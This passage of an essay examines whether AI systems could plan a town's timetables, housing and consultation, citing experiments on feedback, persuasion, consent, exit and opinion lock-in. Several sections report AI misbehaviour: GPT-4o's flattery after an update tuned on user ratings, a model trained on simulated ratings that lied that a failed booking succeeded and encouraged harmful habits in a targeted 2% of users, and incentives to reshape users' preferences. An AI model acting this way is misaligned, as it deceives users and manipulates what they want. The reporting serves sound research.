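A 25-point gap between the AI plans and the residents' own plans would be strong evidence, but a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

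If the AI plans did as well as the residents' plans, and the system had foreseen nearly all the losses people felt, the claim that planners cannot know enough would be much weaker, at least for timetables. If the system predicted survey answers well but failed to foresee those losses, that would suggest accuracy on surveys tells us little about whether a planner understands a place. Timetables are a fairly easy case, so a poor result would count heavily against planning homes and work in the same way.

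A much cheaper trial could come first. The next time a temporary village like Edge Esmeralda gives its residents personal agents, the organisers could ask each resident's agent and housemates in the first week what that resident will miss most after going home. A month after the village closes, they could ask the resident to judge both answers.

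## Would feedback and personal tailoring correct a bad design?

A system that guesses wrongly what residents will miss does little harm if somebody notices and changes the plan in time, and the hopeful case for AI planning depends heavily on such corrections. The system in the town of 5,000 could plan badly in January, read the complaints and do better by March, much as Popper wanted reformers to try one change and learn from it. It could also write a different plan for each household, so that one bad idea would not affect everyone.

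Correcting a bad design requires information about how residents are doing. That information has to cover what matters to them, arrive while the plan can still change, and not be distorted by the plan's effects on the people who supply it. Bus delays meet these conditions well. Passengers care about them, they are recorded within minutes, and a bus that comes 20 minutes late is late whatever the plan has done to people's expectations. Loss of friendship is much harder to detect in time, because few surveys ask about friendship, it fades over years, and people who see less of their friends may get used to it.

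### Better ratings in a lonelier town

Suppose the town's system asks every resident to rate the past month from 1 to 5, and staggers shifts so that buses and shops are less crowded. The rating is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. After five years the figures might look like this:

| Invented figures | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rating | 3.6 | 3.9 |
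| Average wait for a bus | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Residents who saw a friend at home last week | 50% | 35% |
| Residents who helped organise an event last year | 20% | 8% |

These figures are compatible. When asked about their month, people remember the queue that got shorter. The nurse and her friends stop meeting because their free evenings no longer match, but no single month is much lonelier than the one before. The system books the hall and sends the invitations for every event, so fewer residents learn how to run one.

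The average can even rise when nobody has become happier. If 4,000 residents give the town a 4 and 1,000 give it a 2, the average is 3.6. If 500 of the unhappy residents move away and people who give it a 4 take their flats, the average rises to 3.8.

The council could tell the system to count friendships as well, which would help for a while. But a system that earns a higher score for every visit between neighbours might schedule many dinners that people attend out of politeness. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

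### Rules that players voted for

Some experiments have successfully used people's choices to improve a rule. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had groups of four play an online investment game for real money. One player received ten coins in each of the ten rounds, and the other three received between two and ten each. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

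A good rule for this game is hard to write. If everyone gets an equal share of the fund, players can keep their own coins and benefit from what others put in. If the fund instead returns money in proportion to what each player put in, the richest player stays far ahead.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, including how they voted, and then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

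| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were earlier players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The AI's rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Its advantage over the strongest rival disappeared in the most unequal groups, where it won 47.4% of the votes, too close to half to show which of the two players preferred.

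Data on how people really behave helped the researchers design a better rule. A rule they trained on perfectly rational simulated players did worse than the one they trained on imitations of people. When incomes were unequal, the rule trained on rational players gave little to the richest player, who soon stopped contributing, and the group ended up poorer.

Conditions here were unusually favourable for correction because players saw their earnings after every round, tried both rules within half an hour and voted straight away, before either rule could change what they wanted from life. None of these conditions holds for a town's calendar. Koster and colleagues write that their results do not support "AI government", and that a majority could use such a method against a minority.

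In a later game, players liked one rule best but earned more under another. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) gave groups of four a shared pool that shrank as players took from it and grew as they gave back. They trained an AI manager to maximise the players' total earnings. It cut off people who gave nothing back, usually for a few rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. Groups earned about 150% more under the AI manager than under the best simple rule.

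The researchers wrote their own rule based on what the AI manager did. The rule shared out the pool roughly by contribution until the pool was nearly full, and more equally after that. A retrained AI manager still earned slightly more than this rule, but players clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers had explained the rule to them. In the town, residents might similarly accept a slightly longer queue in return for a timetable they could explain to a neighbour, but a system that measured only queues would never offer them that choice.

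### Taxes in simulated economies

*The AI Economist* (2020) applied a similar method to tax. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while an AI planner set their tax rates, and the workers and planner adapted to each other. The planner's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over several standard schemes, including a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When human players replaced the simulated workers, the AI's taxes achieved about the same balance as Saez's formula but did better on a welfare measure that gave more weight to people on low incomes.

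Later work has mostly stayed in simulation. A 2021 version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues reported gains over the standard schemes even when simulated workers learned to game the taxes. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) states that its researchers do not endorse using the learned policies for real policymaking. *LLM Economist* (2025) and *TaxAgent* (2025) use language models to play the taxpayers. *LLM Economist* has 100 taxpayers, all running on one small model, and their skills never change, so it cannot show whether a tax discourages people from learning a trade.

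Results like these also depend on details of the simulation unrelated to tax. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) shows that changing the rules for interaction, such as the order in which agents act or whether they can communicate, can alter the group's outcome even when the agents' preferences and payoffs stay the same. The town's system could test a thousand timetables overnight on simulated residents and improve each time, but it would be fitting its plan to the simulation. Only the MTurk trial tested the AI's tax on people, and it did not reproduce the 16% gain.

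### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions before OpenAI corrected the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

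Before the launch, automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went by the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

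People who trust feedback can fairly point out that the correction took only four days. But it relied on more than the ratings that had helped cause the flattery. OpenAI also watched how people were using the model, and the problem had become a public story. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about it. The company could also go back to an older model. A town can bring back last year's timetable, but that won't bring back a choir that broke up because of the new one.

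Obvious flattery is probably easier to correct than subtle flattery. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host Rob Wiblin worried that flattery might persist because people enjoy hearing that their ideas are good. His guest, MacAskill, expects companies to remove the worst of it but fears that models will keep subtly reinforcing people's political biases.

When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether, many users complained. MacAskill read many of the complaints and thought that lonely people were missing something that had acted like a friend, whereas most commentators concluded that users missed the flattery. It was clear from the complaints that people had lost something, but someone had to read them carefully to find out what.

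The speed of correction also depends on which part of the system is at fault. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the largest language models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals, while models that match people with advertisements can change much faster. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The town's system could fix a bus time overnight, but a habit of the underlying model, such as agreeing too readily with whoever complains, might last for months.

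### Approval and regret

Ratings seem to reveal the mistakes that people recognise but miss many others. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, or in which people handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In some, the AI wrote every message that a person sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

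Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. An AI planner for the town would deal with subjects much closer to relationships and lifestyle than to software.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, for example by writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me", but it was above average when users had adopted a false belief without realising it.

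This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide. People choose which conversations to rate, a rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The classifiers also make mistakes. Risky conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. In a more reassuring test, they generated many replies to 360 difficult prompts and selected the ones that a standard Anthropic *preference model*, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored highest. This did not change the rate of harmful replies much.

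Sharma and colleagues do not treat every lost skill as a harm. Sailors who use GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars still know where they are and go where they want. By this standard, the town would lose little if residents forgot how to book the hall, but more if they forgot how to run a meeting where neighbours disagree, because such meetings are one way they find out what they want and tell the council.

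### Changing the person instead of the plan

A system that learns from ratings can raise them by improving the service or by influencing the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user wanted to travel in such bad weather.

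In another test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Two per cent of the town would be 100 people, too few to show up in an average rating. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often showed nothing unusual. Extra safety training and filters helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

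The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, not how often real people give them. The Claude ratings are some reason to think that a minority of real users also reward bad behaviour.

No malice is necessary for this to happen, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate the first one, which scores −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories at each of *H* steps scores

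−100 + 100 × (*H* − 1) = 100 × (*H* − 2).

This is above zero when *H* is more than 2, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings over a longer period will convert him. The town's staggered shifts could work the same way. Parents who miss family dinners might give bad ratings for a few years, and their grown-up children might then give good ones for decades.

One obvious remedy, judging everything by what people wanted at the start, would create a form of *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer change an arrangement or can do so only with great difficulty. If Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first recorded his preferences, it would keep showing them to him forever and never help him stop believing them. A town run this way would hold residents to the Sunday rules their grandparents liked.

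Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when people's wants change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action. Optimizing a system only for the next few days helps somewhat, since slowly changing people then earns it little reward, but other incentives to influence them can appear. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. That comparison is limited, though, because a friend who helps badly affects only one person and usually hears about it.

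### Five thousand plans from one model

Personal plans would limit some of this damage, since a family that hated one arrangement could have another. But they would replace one plan for everybody only if they really differed, and several studies suggest that language models make things more alike.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported in 2025 that using ChatGPT also made people's ideas less varied in brainstorming experiments. In one task, to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

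Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. If a town's AI system drafted festival plans for families from several countries, those plans could similarly drift towards one country's customs, even though each family had its own draft.

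Feedback may be part of the cause. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model tuned on human ratings, but not when they used an earlier model without this tuning. We would expect this if the tuning teaches a model to give the answer that most people like.

The evidence about opinions is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant expressed more of its opinions. The simulated people in Park and colleagues' study held views that matched their politics too closely, but detailed interviews made them more individual, so tailoring evidently has some effect when a model has detailed information about a person. Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they cannot show whether a town's habits would converge over ten years, or whether its residents would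 tire of the river and start to resist.

### A day off that nobody shares

Even perfect tailoring would fail for the parts of life that people can only have together. In 1929 the Soviet government introduced a continuous working week so that factories never had to stop. It divided workers into five groups, each with a different day off. Workers rested more often than before, but husbands, wives and friends often had different days off. Four friends assigned to groups at random had only a 1 in 125 chance of all having the same one. One worker complained in *Pravda* that a holiday spent alone was no holiday. The government abandoned the system in stages from 1931, partly because it kept families apart and partly because machines broke down when no one worker was responsible for them.

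The value of free time depends a good deal on who else is free. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim reported in 2014 that unemployed Americans feel much better at weekends, and that their mood improves almost as much as that of people with jobs. Unemployed people have no work to escape from, so the likely explanation is that other people are available.

An AI system would do better than the Soviet lottery because it could look up who was friends with whom. It could give the nurse the same day off as her sister. But her sister sings in a choir, the other singers have children at school, and the children have friends. If everybody must share a day off with each of their friends, and chains of friendship connect the whole town, everybody must have the same day off. The system could avoid this only by choosing which friends see less of each other. It cannot make that choice separately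 for each person, because the nurse's day off also affects her sister's.

The same is true of a festival, which needs a crowd on one date, and of a school day, which needs a class. Some people will always miss out, since hospitals cannot close on Sundays. Hospitals usually share the burden by rotating the Sunday shift, and an AI system could plan those rotations well once people had agreed that Sunday was the day to protect.

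In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger revise Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user any experience they want. They argue that the original version treats the good life as a private matter, while the worlds people build shape the lives available to others, including people not yet born. They want technology to leave people the freedom "to be off". The nurse in the town could switch off the planner's advice, but would still live among people whose habits it had shaped.

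### Measuring for ten years

The trials so far have been much too short to settle whether correction works. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, both from 2025, and neither found clear long-term benefits for people's well-being. In one, a British trial led by Lennart Luettgau, about three quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. Two or three weeks afterwards, they were no better off than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies. This trial was longer than most, but it was still too short to detect a change such as a friendship fading over five years.

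A better test would again use 60 neighbourhoods, but give them all the same AI-written plan and follow them for ten years. In 20, the plan would stay fixed. In another 20, the system would revise it every month to raise residents' ratings. In the last 20, the residents would revise it themselves at meetings. If feedback corrects bad designs, the second group should end up clearly better than the first and at least as good as the third.

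Independent interviewers would measure how the neighbourhoods were doing, and nobody would show the system the results, since it might learn to raise those numbers too. Each year they would ask residents whom they had seen that week and whom they could ask for help, and they would also interview people who had moved away. Once a year the system would shut down for a fortnight, and the interviewers would record whether residents could still run a market day and settle a noise dispute.

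Preference shift needs a separate measure. Before the plan began, each resident would list the changes they would regard as a loss. Ten years later, the residents would judge their neighbourhood again, and so would people of similar ages and backgrounds who had never lived there, using a plain description of how residents spent their weeks. Suppose residents of the second group were happy with evenings that they had earlier listed as a loss and that the outsiders also considered a loss. The plan would probably have changed what those residents wanted, especially if residents of the other two groups still agreed with their earlier lists. The new evenings would not necessarily be worse, since people can learn to like better things. But the residents' approval would be partly a product of the plan, so the council could no longer treat it as independent evidence that the plan was good.

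## Could residents refuse, leave or undo the design?

If a plan can change what residents want, their approval does little to protect them. They would be safer if they could refuse the plan before it began, leave without severe hardship, or get it abolished. Tanzania's villagers could at first do none of these things, whereas winners of the Ahmedabad lottery could stay in their existing homes.

### What counts as consent

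Most careful thinking about consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors once relied on patients' trust that "doctor knows best", but during the twentieth century a duty to ask patients replaced this. The planner of the town of 5,000 is in the position of those earlier doctors, and it should have to ask residents for their consent even though it may well know best.

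According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if the person can make her own decisions, agrees voluntarily and understands what she is authorising. Agreement is hardly voluntary if every alternative is unbearable, so the nurse would need somewhere else to live and work if she said no.

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Threatening the nurse with losing her job unless she joined the scheme would be coercion, and telling her that permanent evening shifts were temporary would be manipulation. Giving her honest reasons that she can weigh is persuasion, which does not undermine her consent.

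The nurse could give valid consent without following the planner's mathematics. Bromwich and Millum (2013) begin with a notorious case from 1963, when researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. They think that people who ask for consent must disclose such facts, but that consent can still be valid if the other person does not take in everything. The nurse would still have to understand that one system would assign her flat, her shift and her son's school place, and know how to withdraw.

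### Consent from a better arguer

Suppose the council asks residents to vote on letting the system plan shifts as well as buses, and the system answers each resident's doubts in a private chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what would happen. In the main experiments, British adults rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

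| Persuader | Average gain in agreement over the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

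The AI models won mainly by producing more material. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

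A resident who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check them, and Faden and Beauchamp count information overload among the obstacles to understanding. Consent obtained this way looks doubtful, particularly if some of the claims were false. Out-arguing someone is not coercion, and surgeons can out-argue most of their patients and still obtain valid consent, but a patient can take a week and see another surgeon.

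A town that voted several months after the conversations would avoid most of the AI's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. But the system would keep talking to residents in the meantime, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

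Some decisions also outlast the persuasion that led to them. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation more than four months later, but people had already given the first one. Similarly, if the nurse signed a ten-year lease after a persuasive chat, she would still be bound by it after the chat's effect had faded.

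The participants were paid volunteers reading text from strangers, so the results may exaggerate what would happen in a town. The nurse might be swayed more by one sentence from a neighbour she trusts than by several hundred words from the planner.

Asking the system to explain itself may not solve the problem. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people screened business ideas with AI recommendations. Recommendations without reasons improved their decisions. When the same recommendations came with written justifications, people followed them more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people working without AI. This is a reason for caution about Caputo's hope that explanations will make officials easier to check.

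*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) goes further and argues that a superintelligent governor could not rule legitimately. It applies tests from the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Rawls's test requires that citizens can accept the reasons for using power over them, and Habermas's requires that laws come from discussion among free and equal people. The town's system need not be superintelligent, so it might pass Rawls's test by explaining its decisions clearly. Habermas's test is harder to pass unless the system only drafts options and the residents debate them.

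### Consultation as a number

A council that wanted residents' views could still collect them in a way that changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, apply Scott's idea of legibility to public consultation. They studied 22 documents about three American systems and found that officials recorded the kinds of participation that were easy to count, such as meetings held, and that demands to drop a system altogether rarely fitted these records.

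Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software since 2016 to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six project meetings. According to its own evaluation, the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families the software scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

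In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena think the council treated her objection to the whole practice as one preference to weigh against others. That may be too harsh, because councillors can understand an objection and still vote against it, and documents alone cannot show whether they understood hers.

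Oakland, in California, did better. Its council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a separate privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four things:

- The law created a binding way to say no before any consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so opponents did not have to prove it harmful.
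- The police had to report every year.

Even so, a lawsuit claimed that the police had withheld documents from the commission, which had nine volunteers and no full-time staff. These are only three cases, and all had organised opponents, which a new town might lack.

AI would make consultation cheaper, and so easier to reduce to a statistic. The town's council could truthfully announce that the system had interviewed 4,870 residents and answered 96% of their comments. But if the system sorted comments by topic, it might file "I don't want a machine choosing my hours" under "shifts, dissatisfied". The nurse would then get a slightly better shift, but the system would still choose it.

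### What leaving would cost

*Exit* is the practical ability to leave a community at a bearable cost. If the nurse's home, work, records and friendships all ran through one system, leaving the town could mean replacing all of these at about the same time:

| What she would lose | What makes it hard to replace |
|---|---|
| Her flat | A new landlord wants proof of income, which she may not have until she starts a new job |
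| Her job | Her references and shift history are in the town's system |
| Her son's school place | Other schools may be full in the middle of the year |
| Her records | Another town's software may be unable to read them |
| Her friends | The system arranged the evenings they share, and they are staying |

In an ordinary town, a resident could change jobs and keep her flat, her friends and her son's school. George Pullman's model town near Chicago showed how much it matters to keep housing separate from work. Pullman, who made railway carriages, built the town in the 1880s and was both employer and landlord there. During the depression of the 1890s he cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. His workers went on strike in 1894, and four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses. The proposed town of 5,000 could separate housing from work from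 the start by having one body allocate flats and another allocate shifts.

Voluntary communities sometimes have reasons to make it hard to leave. Members of a traditional kibbutz owned nearly everything in common and took little with them if they left. The economist Ran Abramitzky argues that this made equal sharing possible by helping to keep skilled members who could have earned more elsewhere. A town that promised everyone a flat whatever they earned might also struggle to keep its high earners. Making it easy to leave can therefore weaken a community, and people who want strong communities might not accept that.

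Children cannot leave on their own, and having them makes it harder for parents to leave. The nurse's son would lose his friends by leaving and, if his father stayed, would see much less of him. He could leave at 18, but the system would have started keeping a record of him before he was able to object. The town could let him delete that record. It could also pay for him to spend a term somewhere else at 16, so that he knew another place before deciding whether to stay.

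None of this would help much if every town used the same system. Suppose a system wrongly rejects one in five good applicants for a flat. If the nurse applies to five towns whose systems make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the five towns share one system and one record of her, the chance is still 1 in 5. She would have the right to leave that Nozick wanted, but the other towns would make the same decision about her. Ramsahoye adds that existing states own nearly all land, so people who dislike every available community have little chance of founding another.

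### When a model learns its own opinions

Even residents who never wanted to leave could find the design hard to change if the AI system had helped form their opinions and then treated those opinions as evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically.

Suppose the system tells residents that an early school start does not harm teenagers' sleep. The nurse finds this plausible and says so in her next interview. The system counts her answer as new support for the claim, combines it with similar answers, and tells everyone that residents agree. She takes this as independent confirmation, although her own answer is part of it.

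Let *n* be the number of residents. Let *a* be the weight the system gives to each resident's belief, and *b* the weight each resident gives to the system's summary. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. On each trip around the loop, the confidence that people have put in comes back multiplied by

*n* × *a* × *b*.

With 5,000 residents and both weights at 0.01, the result is 0.5, so the echo halves each time and new evidence about sleep eventually outweighs it. With both weights at 0.02, the result is 2, and the echo doubles each time. Qiu and colleagues prove that whenever the result is above 1, the group's belief will not settle on the truth, however much evidence people collect.

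The thresholds are alarmingly low, but the model assumes that residents never talk to one another and that the AI learns only from them. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust an opinion less as the group behind it grows, which would lower *b* in a large town. The proof applies only to questions with a true answer, such as how much teenagers sleep, and not to questions such as which holidays are best.

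They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which argued about contentious topics such as population decline. The agents consulted an "authority" that they treated as an expert, though it only summarised their own views. After many rounds, the agents' opinions had gathered near one end of the range on all four topics. But the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows how the loop could work rather than how people would react to it.

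The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models, and measured the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend turned downward after each model update they could test, three in all. Over the whole year, the range narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

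A similar problem can arise with one person. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports that a long shared history can lead a model to resist a user's new request or alter the work it delivers. If the nurse had asked for early shifts for six years and now wanted late ones, the system might give her past requests more weight than her new one.

### How earlier schemes ended

People have escaped from planned communities in several ways. Robert Owen's New Harmony, a voluntary community in Indiana, broke up within about two years in the 1820s as members quarrelled and left. In Tanzania, officials lost interest in enforcing the village scheme and many families gradually returned home. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, planned to demolish thousands of villages and rehouse their people in blocks of flats, but the government that replaced him in December 1989 quickly cancelled the plan.

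An AI planner could close some of these routes. It would not lose interest, and it would need fewer officials who might refuse to cooperate, which is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment. A newly elected council might want to abolish it but no longer have anyone who knew how to run the buses.

Optimists can reply that the old schemes were hard to undo for reasons that would matter much less with AI. Brasília's planners built in concrete, and their superblocks are still standing, but the town could restore last year's timetable overnight because it is software. AI could also make leaving easier. The nurse's agent could search for jobs, flats and schools in 50 towns at once, arrange for them to start in the same month, and convert her records into the next hospital's format. The matching software at Edge Esmeralda suggests that agents could also help her meet people when she arrived.

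An AI agent could help residents leave by handling paperwork and timetables, but it could not move their friendships. It would also need their records, which the system holding them might not release. Whether AI made leaving easier would depend largely on who controlled the agent and the records.

### Safeguards

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that people approve whatever an AI writes on their behalf, that it offer several options instead of one, and that its help be optional. It also recommends deliberate friction, so that people think before reaching a conclusion. During a referendum, the town could add friction by limiting the planner to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, since a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over debaters in the persuasion experiments.

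Engineers could weaken the loop between a model and its users by training the model to recognise recycled opinions. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), which tested models with simulated people, training them to discount repeated reports reduced three measures of error by 65% to 77% in one model family and 79% to 91% in another. More simply, the town could ask residents for their views before showing them any summary. It could also judge the school day by how long teenagers sleep rather than by earlier approval, as *Innovating with Generative AI* advises for business ideas.

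Staff who can overrule the system are another protection. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis that found the Allegheny software's scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county followed up a report. Workers reduced the gap to 9% by considering each case as a whole.

A more ambitious safeguard is for residents to own the system. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. She found that the lasting ones tended to share certain features, such as rules that most of the people affected could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and cheap, local ways to settle disputes. In the town, a cooperative could hold residents' records, as a credit union holds its members'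 savings, and hand over the nurse's records when she left.

Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that companies may call a system open while keeping essential parts closed, that some people will use a shared resource without helping to maintain it, and that few communities can afford the computing power. The town could not train a leading model itself. It could run a model whose weights are public, so that no supplier could alter or withdraw it, but the town would still need residents willing to spend their evenings on committees. Those residents would have a good deal of power over the others.

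### Records that would settle the question

Much of the dispute about refusal, exit and lock-in concerns facts that a town could record.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Can residents refuse? | How many proposals the council dropped after residents rejected them |
| Was their consent stable? | Whether a second vote gives the same result after six months without campaigning |
| Can they leave? | How much time and money leavers spent, compared with leavers from similar towns |
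| Can they undo the design? | How many days the town needs to change supplier, or to manage without one |
| Are opinions freezing? | Whether the range of views narrows after each update, compared with towns that have no such system |

The critics would have a weak case on exit and consent if residents paid no more to leave than people leaving ordinary towns, and usually voted the same way the second time. If the council consulted everyone but never dropped a proposal, the critics' case on refusal would be strong.

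Even if few people leave, residents may not be content, so an interviewer independent of the town should also ask them every year whether they want to leave, and check two years later how many of those who said yes are still there.
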